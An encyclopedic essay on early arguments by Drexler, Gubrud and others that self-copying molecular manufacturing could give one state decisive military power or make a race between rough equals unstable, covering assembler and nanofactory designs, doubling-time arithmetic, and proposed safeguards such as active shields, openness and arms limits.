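# Early warnings that molecular manufacturing would give one state decisive military power

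## Molecular manufacturing and what a decisive advantage means

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building large products with machinery that controls where each chemical bond forms. Nobody has done it. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and over the next two decades a few writers warned about its effect on the balance of military power. A factory able to make almost any product, including another factory, could double its own capacity within hours, and a state that owned one could multiply its arsenal within days. Drexler thought the first power to succeed could dominate the others. The physicist Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, expected several powers to develop the technology at about the same time, and feared that each would then have reason to strike first.

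All of these warnings concern a hypothetical technology, and the speeds, costs and doubling times behind them come from design calculations. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, uses the later name for the same proposal. It reports no scientific consensus that the technology is feasible even in principle, and no generally accepted proof or refutation of its feasibility.

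### How the machines would work

Chemists ordinarily mix molecules in a solution and let them collide at random, steering the outcome indirectly through temperature, concentration and the choice of ingredients. Molecular manufacturing would replace the random collisions with positional control. A tiny arm would hold a reactive molecule at its tip, carry it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and press until a bond formed, with the push supplying energy where the reaction needed it. This is called mechanosynthesis, and Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace it to an argument Drexler made in 1981. He reasoned that heat keeps atoms vibrating, but in typical structures they move only a modest fraction of the distance to their neighbours, so a tool could still hit the intended atom.

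An assembler is Drexler's name for a molecular machine that would build structures by positioning reactive molecules. The closest thing that already works is the ribosome, the machine in living cells that reads a strand of genetic instructions and adds amino acids one at a time to a growing protein. An assembler would follow instructions in the same way, but it would form several kinds of bond instead of one and control the position and orientation of each new piece in three dimensions. In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler designed an arm for this job, about 100 nanometres long and made of some four million atoms, and calculated that it might misplace as few as one molecule in 10^15. He wrote in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers could not build every structure that could exist.

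An arm that places molecules one at a time makes very little. Chris Phoenix, research director of a small policy group called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, calculated in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) that a single device working at a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. The scheme therefore needs an enormous number of arms, and the proposal is to have the arms build more arms.

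Drexler's 1986 design, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, is a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape and converts its instructions into arm movements and tool changes. The tape is a polymer molecule whose bumps encode the instructions, much as holes do in punched paper. Conveyors bring in molecules for energy and for building. Drexler estimated that the whole system, including extra arms, chemical processors and a simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a margin. At a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

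That figure is its doubling time, the time a self-copying production system takes to make another of equal capacity. If the doubling time is T, one machine becomes 2^(t/T) machines after a time t. A lone assembler whose copies sat idle would make thirty-six of them in ten hours. If the copies also copied themselves, the population would double thirty-six times in those ten hours, to over 68 billion. Drexler said that the population would weigh a ton in less than a day. This is correct: an assembler of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, so reaching a ton takes some 66 doublings, or a bit more than eighteen hours. The calculation assumes an imaginary bottle that never runs short of prepared chemicals or energy. Real growth would stop when either ran out.

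The last step in making a large product, such as an aircraft, is convergent assembly, which joins small pieces into larger ones. In Phoenix's design, each fabricator makes one cube 200 nanometres across. Simple robots join eight cubes into a cube with twice the edge, larger robots join eight of those, and so on. After nineteen stages, the result is a block about 10.5 centimetres across, containing roughly 10^17 of the original cubes. Every stage does nearly the same job, so the whole factory needs only a few designs. Phoenix estimated that a production run would take hours and that a factory about a metre across would deliver eight five-centimetre blocks per run. He also pointed out that a product could unfold afterwards to a size larger than the factory. Drexler's 1992 factory design, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also describes, would make a one-kilogram object in about an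 hour through ten stages of assembly.

Phoenix thought that present-day engineers could design all of this except the fabricator that does the chemistry. In his paper, he assumes that one exists.

### From assemblers to factories

The particles and coatings that companies now sell as nanotechnology have little to do with molecular manufacturing. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres. That definition covers carbon nanotubes and DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into designed shapes. Open Philanthropy explains that neither counts as atomically precise manufacturing, because neither allows anyone to program the manufacture of large objects. Drexler (2006) gives a rather sour account of the word's spread in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition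 of his book. He says that researchers who already worked on small particles and thin films found that interest in their work multiplied once they called it nanotechnology, and that they then had good reason to distance themselves from his self-copying machines.

By that time, Drexler himself had dropped the free-standing machines. He wrote that further study had shown an approach based on tiny replicating assemblers to be needlessly complex and inefficient. *Nanosystems* replaced them with what later writers call a nanofactory, a self-contained factory, desktop-sized or larger, in which fixed molecular machines make products. None of these machines moves about freely or takes material from its surroundings, and a fabricator removed from the factory would be inert.

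The change eliminates the free-roaming replicator but leaves the military argument almost intact, since a nanofactory can still make another nanofactory. *Nanosystems* projects production systems that double their capital stock in less than 10^4 seconds, or under three hours. Drexler's 2006 letter describes a ten-kilogram factory that produces its own weight in goods in hours or less, with raw materials as the main cost. At those figures, twenty-five doublings would turn one desktop machine into more than 300,000 tonnes of factories in just under three days, if anyone could supply the feedstock and power. A general staff would care about the speed and the price, and about the fact that a factory that makes laptops from one data file can make missile parts from another the same day.

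### Runaway machines, lone attackers and states

People who worried about molecular manufacturing worried about at least three different things, and popular accounts often run them together.

The best-known scenario is "gray goo", in which machines escape human control. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Robert Freitas later called this global ecophagy. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, listed five capabilities that a gray-goo device would need to fit into one small body: movement through the environment, a protective shell, a full set of blueprints with the computers to read them, a metabolism able to break down random chemicals, and the means of fabrication. The Center judged that nobody would build such a device by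 accident and that it had essentially no military value. A weapon that consumes everything would be of little use to an army that hopes to hold the ground afterwards. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway replicators had drawn attention away from serious matters, including strategic competition.

A different fear concerns individuals, and its most famous statement is Bill Joy's *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, observed that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale activities. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials. Self-replication would amplify the damage,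 because one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared the "empowerment of extreme individuals".

The military warnings are about what states could do with molecular manufacturing that works as intended. In them, one government acquires so much force that no other can resist it, or several governments acquire it at the same time and cannot trust one another. Joy had nearly the opposite fear, that destructive power would spread to too many hands. A remedy for that, such as keeping every factory under one authority, might give that authority the dominance the military writers warned about.

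### Decisive advantage and the two kinds of instability

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to disarm or dominate all rivals with acceptable losses. The wording comes partly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an edge, in technology and in other respects, sufficient for "complete world domination". He was mainly considering whether an artificial intelligence could gain one. Writers on nanotechnology had described the idea well before he defined the term. Gubrud described a nation whose lead in molecular manufacturing would let it disarm every potential rival, perhaps with few casualties, though he thought it implausible that any nation would ever be so far ahead.

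A decisive advantage is always relative to the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. During the Cold War, for example, each superpower could destroy the other, but neither could dictate to it. The qualifier "at acceptable cost" is needed because a state might destroy nearly all of a rival's warheads and still lose several cities to the rest. Whether its leaders would accept that trade depends more on the leaders themselves than on what the state can manufacture.

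States can also be in danger when none of them holds such an advantage. Gubrud described this danger with two terms from Cold War strategic theory. The first, arms-race instability, exists when building faster than a rival yields a significant advantage, so each side feels pressure to surge ahead even if both would prefer to go slowly. The race is stable when a rival can match any extra effort and small leads bring little advantage.

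In crisis instability, moving or striking first yields a significant advantage, so each side feels pressure to pre-empt. A bank run works this way. Most depositors would happily leave their money in the bank, but a rumour is enough to make everyone withdraw, because those who withdraw early get paid in full and those who wait may get nothing. In a military crisis, the equivalent of withdrawing early might be mobilizing, seizing an objective, or launching an all-out attack.

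Self-copying production has the most direct effect on the arms race. If two rivals have the same doubling time T and one starts later by a delay d, the late starter is behind by a factor of 2^(d/T) for as long as both keep doubling. Gubrud's rule of thumb was that each lost generation of replicators means roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in forces. The danger of a given delay therefore depends heavily on T. With the fifteen-minute replication time that he considered possible, an hour's delay puts the late starter at a sixteen-to-one disadvantage. With the 10,000 seconds that *Nanosystems* gives as an upper figure, an hour's delay leaves the leader less than a third stronger, and it takes a full day to fall behind by about four hundred to one.

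A military technology can also create both a decisive advantage and crisis instability. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines new military technologies that set off arms races "in which whoever strikes first has a decisive advantage". Either of two equally matched rivals could then gain that advantage by striking first.

The main writings on the military danger, in order of date:

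- 1986: Drexler's *Engines of Creation* warns that the first power to develop assemblers could dominate the rest.
- 1991: *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the book *Unbounding the Future*, sketches a scenario in which Japan, Europe and the United States race for molecular manufacturing.
- 1997: Gubrud, at the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, argues that a confrontation between rough equals would be unstable.
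- April 2003: the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology publishes a list of eleven risks, which KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) reports and which includes an unstable arms race.
- August 2003: Phoenix calls for planning towards some form of international administration, in an article that KurzweilAI's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) summarizes.
- 2005: IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay by the Center's Mike Treder, argues that countries able to make everything at home would lose an incentive to stay on good terms.
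- 2005: Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, surveys military uses of nanotechnology in general and considers limits on them in advance.
- 2008: Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, tell the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference that a fast-moving arms race could lead to global war.

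## Drexler's view that the first power to succeed would dominate

Drexler made his case about states in two chapters of *Engines of Creation*, "Engines of Destruction" and "Strategies and Survival". The chapters are mostly advice to the democracies, and he had the Soviet Union in mind as their rival. He made much the same claims about advanced AI as about assemblers. He thought someone would develop these technologies whatever anyone did, and he wanted his readers to care who did so first.

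### The argument step by step

He never set the argument out as a list, but it has six steps:

1. Assemblers can copy themselves, so a state with a few of them can soon have an enormous number.
2. Assemblers can make almost anything, so the same machines can turn out weapons as readily as consumer goods, and better weapons than existing factories can produce.
3. Engineers can design products before any assembler exists, which Drexler called design-ahead. Plans for the weapons can therefore be waiting when the first assemblers start work.
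4. The first state to succeed can therefore create a "decisive military force", perhaps not overnight but with unprecedented speed.
5. Its rivals will have no assemblers yet, or far fewer, so for a time its advantage will be overwhelming.
6. Nobody can predict who would win an open-ended arms race between powers that all have assemblers. The leader will therefore probably use its temporary advantage to make sure that no opponent catches up.

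The fourth step depends on all three before it. Fast replication alone would not give a state military power. Brewer's yeast doubles in about an hour and a half, but it mostly makes more yeast. A machine that could make anything except a copy of itself would be a very good workshop, but it could not multiply into a vast industry. Without design-ahead, the leader would have that industry but no designs for it to build, and might spend its whole lead building and testing prototypes. *Nanosystems* is an example of design-ahead, since it works out the design of an arm for a machine that no one can build. Rivals can prepare designs too, and a late starter with a finished set would lack only the assemblers. Design-ahead therefore shortens the time from breakthrough to arsenal for everyone, and it favours the leader only while the others have no assemblers.

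The sixth step is a hedged prediction about how a government would behave. Drexler reasoned that a leading power that passed up the chance to stop a rival from catching up would risk its survival in a contest it might lose. He did not say what stopping a rival would involve. It could mean anything from withholding tools to conquest, and this omission causes problems later in his plan.

Drexler called whoever developed assemblers first the "leading force". He assumed that some government or group of governments would control it, since assemblers would be too strategically important for any state to leave alone. He then asked readers to imagine that they could set its policy.

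### A state that no longer needs its people

Drexler thought this power worse than nuclear weapons because of the limits on what nuclear weapons can do, rather than the number of people either could kill. A bomb can destroy an army or terrify a population, but it cannot occupy a province or govern one. Nuclear-armed governments have failed to put down guerrillas and social unrest with these weapons. He therefore allowed that unilateral nuclear disarmament, backed by non-violent resistance, made some sense, since an invader would still have to govern people who refused to cooperate.

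Drexler wrote that an aggressive state with assemblers could seize and rule even a nation of Gandhis. It could fill a country with miniature surveillance devices and have machines listen to the recordings. It could also adapt medical devices designed to repair cells and use them to tranquillize or alter whole populations.

The dominant state might also have no use for the people it ruled. Most people in most states work, are growing up to work, or are raising future workers, and most of that work consists of making, moving or growing things. Assemblers would do it without them. If advanced AI also replaced engineers and administrators, a state could prosper while discarding anyone it chose. Drexler thought the result would depend on the state's purpose. A democracy that no longer needed taxpayers might open up some attractive possibilities, but a state that had evolved to exploit people might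 eliminate them. He observed that totalitarian governments had killed their own citizens by the millions even when they needed their labour and mass murder was hard to organize. The one consolation he offered was that a state able to enslave people biologically would probably kill them instead.

Drexler's historical examples both support and weaken his argument, since the killings he cites show that a government's need for workers never protected people much. The argument also depends heavily on his forecast about AI. A government with assemblers alone might make armoured vehicles in an afternoon, but it would still need people to crew them, and soldiers and police willing to obey.

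### The strategies he rejected

Given all this, the obvious response is to stop. Drexler considered several ways of doing so and thought that all of them would fail.

Drexler thought a local or national ban would stop research only where ordinary people have the power to pass one, so even a fully successful ban would leave the lead to a more repressive state. He also thought campaigns for such bans would use up activists' energy and turn worried researchers, who ought to be allies, into opponents.

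Drexler thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising, but still close to impossible. Negotiators can define what a nuclear ban covers because nuclear weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals. Biochemistry, however, leads to assemblers in small steps, each with medical and economic rewards, and no step is a natural place to stop. A ban would also be hard to inspect, because a dangerous replicator would be microscopic, unlike a reactor, and no one could be sure that some laboratory was not close to a breakthrough. Drexler's later move to nanofactories weakens this point a little, because inspectors would be looking for a visible machine, though a desktop factory is still far easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

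Suppressing research by force would require one power to conquer and occupy hostile states that had nuclear weapons. If it succeeded, it would have shown itself willing to use massive force, yet everyone else would have to trust it to hold back its own research and monitor the whole world for ever. Drexler expected the monitoring to fail at some point, and no one would have been allowed to work openly on defences before then.

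Drexler thought the opposite course, a secret crash programme by the democracies, was hardly safer. So many people would work on it for so many years that the Soviet leadership would find out. Soviet analysts would suspect a subtle and decisive weapon, and the leadership might attack while it still could.

That leaves a balance of power, which had kept a sort of peace for four decades. The old balance had tolerated technological lags of several years, but Drexler thought that with fast replicators a lag of a single day could be fatal. The two blocs could in principle keep level by developing the technology together, and he took this idea seriously. Arms negotiators try to hinder each other and quarrel over words, whereas engineers on a joint project share a goal and a language of mathematics and diagrams. The Americans and Soviets had also flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. His objection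 was that the balance would be unstable in a crisis, like a standoff between two gunmen with weapons drawn, who may be evenly matched although the one who shoots first removes the threat. Gubrud later built his case on this instability, but in 1986 Drexler gave it one paragraph in an argument for keeping ahead.

### His own plan

Drexler wanted the cooperating democracies to keep their lead without frightening anyone. They needed a comfortable lead, because a government that thought it was losing might panic and drop its precautions. To reassure the Soviets, the democracies would avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory. They would also invite Soviet participation, even if they expected a refusal, and give the work to institutions whose aims were very hard to change.

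The leading force would also have to get through a dangerous interval in which it could build replicators but not yet defend against them. Drexler expected dangerous replicators to be far easier to design than anything that could stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. The leading force would therefore have to contain the technology first. Walls or a laboratory in space would help, as would assemblers with a built-in counter that stops them after a fixed number of copies, or assemblers that need a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. The leading force would also keep the details of the first assemblers secret.

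Drexler's most inventive device is the sealed assembler laboratory, a unit about the size of a thumb that plugs into a computer. The user directs assemblers in a tiny workspace inside it. Only information can leave the unit, and breaking it open destroys the contents. He hoped this would let large numbers of people experiment with assemblers without anyone being able to carry one away.

The sealed laboratories would also be used to test active shields, the automated defences that Drexler wanted in place permanently. Against dangerous replicators, a shield would consist of molecular machines that patrolled the environment much as white blood cells patrol the body. Engineers, biologists and hobbyists would pit attackers against defenders in the laboratories until they found a defence that reliably won. Drexler could not describe the shields in any detail and argued for them mainly by analogy.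 Cells have held off viruses, and bodies have held off bacteria, through a billion years of competition. Defenders have the advantages of prepared positions, local knowledge and stockpiles, and he saw no reason why assemblers should take these away.

Drexler used the more familiar example of a space-based system that shoots down nuclear missiles to show how a defence could protect without threatening. An ordinary system could also shoot down the other side's satellites or enforce a blockade. Drexler imagined one that would fire only at a massive flight of missiles, could not tell whose they were, and could not be ordered by any general to do anything else. It would lie between the two sides like a mountain range, and foreign inspectors could examine its design and watch key stages of its production. However, recognizing a hostile replicator among all the legitimate ones is much harder than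 detecting a large and unmistakable missile launch, and someone has to write the rules for doing so.

### Dominance comes before the shield

Drexler gave one more reason to think shields would work, though it fits poorly with the rest. If the leading force has already kept its opponents from catching up, he wrote, the shields will never face an attack backed by the resources of half a continent. They will be more like a police force, dealing with whatever an attacker can collect in secret inside the protected territory.

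The defence is feasible partly because the sixth step of Drexler's argument would already have happened. Otherwise, the shields would face an equal power that could design attacks openly and on an industrial scale, and Drexler had said that the outcome of such a race was hard to predict. The shields might protect people from terrorists, accidents and small states, but not from the leading force, which would have built them.

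The unthreatening posture has the same difficulty. To keep a rival from catching up, the leading force would have to stop work in the rival's laboratories, which Drexler had said ordinary inspection could not find. A shield spread through the rival's soil and air might find them, but the rival's government would see the shield as a foreign police force on its territory, even if its owners had promised to respect the border. The leading force might win consent by sharing the medicine and the cheap goods while keeping unrestricted assemblers to itself. A rival that accepted would give up any chance of resisting if the terms later changed.

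Drexler presented dominance as likely whatever people preferred, so his plan can be read more charitably as an attempt to put that power in the least dangerous hands. On that reading the plan is not circular, because he took the concentration of power as given. He said roughly this near the end of the second chapter, where he concluded that nobody could stop these technologies, so people would have to cope with a greater concentration of power than any in history.

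### Checks and openness

Drexler wanted to control the leading force by extending the institutions that restrain democratic governments. Those governments can already devastate continents and imprison or kill their own citizens, and people live with this because the governments are fairly tame. He credited this to representative government, the rule of law, due process and free speech, with a free press and an independent research community to watch the bureaucracies. The leading force would have internal checks and balances, and the public would be able to see its purposes and methods.

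This answer is reasonable for the citizens of the leading state, at least at first, but foreigners would have no vote there. Some of the leverage citizens have had over governments came from the government's need for taxes and recruits, and by Drexler's own account the technology would remove that need. The institutions would then depend on law and habit alone, when the temptation to abuse power would be much greater.

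Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued in *The Weapon of Openness* that openness was a source of strength for a country in such a race. He defined openness as public access to the information people need to make public decisions. Kantrowitz was a professor of engineering at Dartmouth, a former chairman of the Avco-Everett Research Laboratory and an adviser to the Foresight Institute, which published the essay. He took the title phrase from the physicist Niels Bohr, who believed that a democracy gains more from openness than its adversaries gain from reading what it publishes.

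Kantrowitz drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who described science as a process of trial and the elimination of error. Secrecy hampers both. An outsider with a new idea usually has to win support outside a hierarchy before anyone inside will listen, which is much harder when the project is classified. Kantrowitz also distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anybody important, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people protect for the sake of prestige or money. Critics in open science attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight that the stronger party wins. Over the years, more officials also learn to use classification to hide failures and get ahead of rivals.

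Kantrowitz's best example is cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency, had objected to open research on codes because it might show other countries that theirs were insecure. Kantrowitz inferred that the agency believed foreign secret programmes would miss what a few mathematicians working in public would find, and he argued that the same might be true of America's. He proposed cheap, unclassified research programmes, separate from the secret ones, on the science behind contested weapons such as the planned American missile defence. His evidence is thin, because he cites one agency's complaint and does not compare results, and he admitted that researchers like himself start with a strong bias towards openness. He ended by listing Drexler's assemblers among the coming technologies whose military uses might have an impact comparable to that of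 nuclear weapons.

Kantrowitz was writing about a long rivalry in peacetime, and he conceded that secrecy can work for a short time in an emergency. New organizations, such as the scientific bodies set up at the start of the Second World War, may do well in secret before the bad habits take hold. The weeks after an assembler breakthrough would be such an emergency. His argument therefore supports Drexler's plan most during the years of research before the breakthrough, when openness might help a democracy arrive first, and least when the leader acquires its arsenal.

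In cryptography, publishing a weakness in a code lets everyone who uses the code repair it, whereas publishing a working method for building assemblers would give the capability to every government that could follow it. Drexler therefore wanted the early details kept secret. He thought inspectors could learn what a system does without learning how to make it. That is plausible for a single shield but much less so for a general-purpose factory, because inspectors could satisfy themselves about the shield and still not know what else the same machines had made.

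### The scenario of 1991

*Unbounding the Future*, which Drexler wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, came out five years after *Engines of Creation* and imagined the plan going wrong without a villain. In the version on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, the Cold War is over and the great powers have been at peace for years, but economic disputes have soured their alliance. An isolated and defensive Japan builds the first molecular manipulator in a government-funded laboratory, with no foreigners on the project, and keeps its methods secret.

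The secrecy barely slows anyone. A French laboratory soon builds an assembler that works on somewhat different principles, and an American project funded by the Department of Defense follows a year later. Meanwhile, Japan's second-generation assemblers are making small quantities of sensors and electronic devices, some of which are worth having even at a hundred dollars per molecule. Designs that would cut the price below a trillionth of a dollar have not yet been built.

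Strategists in every bloc start to simulate wars fought with the technology and are shaken by the results. The longer they look, the more ways they find for a technologically superior power to safely pre-empt all its opponents at once, some of which need not kill anyone. Defences against such moves seem possible in principle, but not in time. Molecular manufacturing would defend very well against older weapons, and even a leak-proof missile shield looks practical for a defender who can build equipment a thousand times more cheaply. None of the powers is especially hostile, but military planners have to consider what others could do as well as what they intend. The technology matures in secret as weapons systems meant for pre-emptive use while negotiators try to keep pace, and the story ends before the outcome is known.

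The story changes the 1986 argument, although it was written as a warning and is not evidence that events would go this way. In the 1986 argument, the breakthrough quickly led to overwhelming force, but in the story years seem to pass between the first clumsy assembler and cheap mass production, and the followers use that time to catch up. The first power to build an assembler may therefore not be the first to have an arsenal, in which case step five fails. The "cooperating democracies", which Drexler had treated as a single leading force, have also become rivals.

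### Later restatements

By the early 2000s, Drexler was complaining that the United States had stopped trying to develop molecular manufacturing. In his 2006 letter, he wrote that the organizers of the National Nanotechnology Initiative had not invited a single speaker on the subject or spent any money on it. In a statement printed in the 2004 blog post *National Nanotechnology 'Disarmament' Initiative*, he said that molecular manufacturing would bring a greater revolution in military affairs than the change from hand-made spears to mass-produced guns, and that it was unwise to be on the wrong side of such a gap. He argued that terrorists could not disarm or conquer the United States, given its military superiority, but that a policy of denial put the country on a path to "unilateral disarmament". Drexler had earlier objected to local bans on the same grounds.

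Drexler told other audiences much the same. In an open letter to the US president, published by Edge, he promised computers a billion times more powerful and aerospace vehicles with 98% less structural mass, and called such technologies strategically decisive. In *Why you should care about molecular nanotechnology*, he warned that hostile forces could use molecular factories to make decisively powerful new weapons.

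In *The stealth threat*, Siegel (2007) interviewed Drexler for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about the possibility of a miniature arms race, how science and industry could prevent the exploitation of manufacturing processes, and which threats the public should worry about. The same issue included a much more optimistic essay by the chemist Mark Ratner and Dan Ratner. They argued that halting nanotechnology because of unfounded concerns would only do harm, and that the field was "minutes from dawn".

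Drexler's tone was calmer by the time the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) took notes of a conversation with him. He still expected the technology to make new and powerful weapons possible. He suggested that universities might one day study the policy questions as they study nuclear policy, and he thought some of those questions would have no nuclear counterpart.

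## The view that equal rivals would be driven to strike first

The 1991 story in *Unbounding the Future* breaks off with several friendly powers secretly arming against one another. Mark Gubrud thought the real danger was similar. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he argued that several states would acquire molecular manufacturing at about the same time and that an armed peace between them would not last.

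Gubrud was partly arguing against the optimism in Washington after the 1991 war over Kuwait, when Pentagon planners spoke of a "revolution in military affairs" in which precision weapons, stealth aircraft and satellites would guarantee quick victories with few losses. He pointed out that Iraq had been outnumbered, a generation behind in technology and without allies, so its defeat was no guide to a war between equals. He thought people who imagine future weapons usually assume that the enemy will lack them and will behave as expected.

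### Why he thought a decisive lead unlikely

Unlike Drexler, Gubrud doubted that any state would gain a decisive lead. In 1997 nobody was racing to build assemblers, because nobody was close. He expected a race to begin once they seemed about five years' work away, with the United States, Japan and Europe in front and Russia, China, India, Israel and others joining in.

Gubrud based his doubt mostly on cost. A country that wants a technology early has to pay for work that the rest of science would have done a few years later. He thought this cost would rise so steeply that even the United States would have to spend a great deal to gain a few years. Followers could spend much less by arriving slightly later, so a country that could never afford a Manhattan Project might not be far behind. He also expected governments to be sceptical unless some threat alarmed them, as one had at the start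 of the American atomic bomb project. Without such a threat, researchers would have to justify their budgets with useful products, and the industry would grow up in several countries at once.

If one country did pull ahead quickly, it would have at most a few years to impose a world order that kept competitors down. Gubrud doubted that it would do so. He thought politicians would hesitate to attack a large nuclear arsenal, and that the leaders of a democracy would recoil even from an unprovoked war on a big country without nuclear weapons.

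Gubrud and Drexler disagree mainly about whether the leader would use its advantage. Drexler expected that it would, whereas Gubrud expected it to hesitate until the others caught up. A lead of a few years would be enormous if factories doubled in hours, so the laggards would have to rely on their nuclear weapons and on the leader's reluctance to start a war. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 slightly supports Gubrud's view, because it ended without an attack on the Soviet Union. But the American arsenal was small, and the United States could not have multiplied it in a week.

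Fear of a decisive lead would matter even if nobody ever gained one. Gubrud thought the most compelling reason to expect an arms race was each state's determination to rule out such a lead.

### The pressure to build first

Cheap self-copying production would let a state build an arsenal many times larger than its present one at almost no cost. Gubrud did not believe that rivals would hold back for long. One of them would start to add forces, perhaps slowly and cautiously. The others would notice and respond, and soon all of them would be doubling and redoubling their forces.

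In an ordinary arms race, a government that sees its rival build a hundred tanks can build a hundred of its own the next year. In the race Gubrud described, a state that missed two generations of copying would be outnumbered about four to one, and he thought an advantage of only a few to one might be enough to ensure that a surprise attack succeeded. In his account, self-copying machines would multiply for some hours until they ran short of materials or energy, then make a second set of production machines, which would make the weapons. The whole process might take a day.

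The eventual shortage makes the advantage of an early start temporary. A state that begins some hours before its rival is far stronger until the rival reaches its own limits too. After that, their relative strength depends on their territories and technologies. The early starter therefore has a reason to attack before the gap closes. Altmann, in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), calls this "early-advantage instability" and adds it to the two kinds of instability that Cold War theorists had described.

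Gubrud thought that either of two unequal rivals might strike first. A state that knew its technology was slightly inferior might start building in secret and, once discovered, feel compelled to use its lead before losing it. A superpower with a large older arsenal might see a newcomer building quickly and attack while it still could.

These speeds are for mature machines. Gubrud expected the first systems to be slower, to use more energy, and to need specialized feedstocks and special facilities such as vats of fluid. Altmann likewise thought growth within hours or days was implausible at first, though conceivable later. This complicates Gubrud's claim that the danger would be greatest when the technology first appeared, because production would be slowest then.

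He also argued that no government could be confident of its ability to retaliate, because new kinds of weapon would appear in quick succession. Many would be secret and untested, and some would exist only as designs ready for production. His precedent was the period between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. At the end of that period, long-range missiles cut the warning of an attack to minutes, before either side had settled into mutual deterrence. This separate reason for his claim depends only on rapid and confusing change, so it would hold even if factories took months to double.

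### The pressure to strike first

The build-up would also change what happens in a crisis. During the Cold War, each superpower could hide missile submarines, so neither could hope to destroy all the other's weapons at once. Gubrud thought that swarms of tiny sensors would make it impossible to hide anything as large as a submarine, and that late in a race, small fighting machines of every size would fill the sea, with the two sides' forces mixed together.

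Forces mixed in this way are open to a simultaneous surprise attack. The attacker sends an encrypted order shortly beforehand, and then all its machines fire on their nearest opponents at once. The victim may have programmed its machines to counterattack automatically, but a warning can travel no faster than light. Light takes about a thirtieth of a second to cross a battlefield 10,000 kilometres wide, and a projectile moving at one kilometre per second covers about 33 metres in that time. If the opposing machines are closer together than that, the shots land before a warning from one end of the battlefield can reach the other.

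As the number of machines grows, they get closer together and need less time to strike. Putting eight times as many machines in the same volume halves the average distance between neighbours, and self-copying factories could do that in three doublings. A confrontation that was fairly safe at low numbers would therefore become steadily more dangerous, even if neither side's intentions changed.

Gubrud thought the same reasoning applied even more strongly in orbit, where weapons would be faster and some might be beams travelling at or near the speed of light. It applied less well on land. Missiles massed at a border could do terrible damage in the first minutes of a war, but adding more would not bring the strike time towards zero, because they would still have to cross the defender's territory.

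Gubrud's case for striking first is strong for forces in close contact but much weaker for whole countries. A state that took control of the oceans in an instant would still face the enemy's homeland, where factories could start replacing the losses the same day. It would have to strike those factories too, and surprise would help it least there. Gubrud considered a commander who hoped to confine the fighting to contested zones and rely on mutual deterrence to protect the homelands. He did not think such limits would hold, but he conceded that nuclear weapons ought to deter anyone from testing those limits.

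### Less trade and more to fight over

Gubrud also expected molecular manufacturing to reduce trade, which is one of the restraints on war because it gives governments a shared interest in a stable world. If countries could make most goods locally from common materials, they would gradually stop trading both raw materials and finished products, and that shared interest would fade. IEET's 2005 essay repeated this premise.

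The domestic effects might be worse. Gubrud expected unemployed urban populations and demagogues exploiting their fears. Poor countries that relied on selling labour or raw materials would lose their customers and depend on advanced states for the new technology. Those states might demand political loyalty in return, and he predicted a partial return to imperialism as the major powers competed for client states.

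States would also be able to mine and build on a large scale in the oceans, Antarctica and space. Some governments would want to divide these places fairly as the common heritage of mankind, while others would claim whatever they reached first and send weapons to hold it. Gubrud thought this dispute was the one most likely to cause serious hostility even between democracies that had been allies.

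Countries able to live on local materials would seem to have little reason to fight over the seabed. Gubrud said that most nations had enough natural resources for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. Presumably he thinks the arms race makes resources valuable, because once every state has built all that its own matter and energy allow, the one with more territory can build more weapons. In that case, ending the arms race would remove much of the demand for new territory.

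The argument about trade is only moderately convincing. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and fought anyway, so trade does not always restrain governments. Losing it would make war somewhat more likely without giving anyone a new reason to start one. The argument about mixed forces does not need the economic premise. Gubrud wrote that separate armed forces within reach of each other carry the potential for war even where there is no ill will.

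### Gubrud's remedy and its weak point

Apart from continued nuclear disarmament, Gubrud thought the most important step available in 1997 was a general treaty against weapons in space. It would bar states from placing or testing destructive devices in orbit, or targeting objects in space from the ground. This follows from his argument, since opposing forces could strike each other fastest in orbit. He also wanted governments to settle who owns the resources of the oceans and space before anyone could exploit them.

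For molecular manufacturing itself, he proposed limiting the quantity of arms. States would promise not to mass-produce them or prepare facilities to do so. To make the promise credible, they would let treaty partners keep agreed monitoring equipment on their territory.

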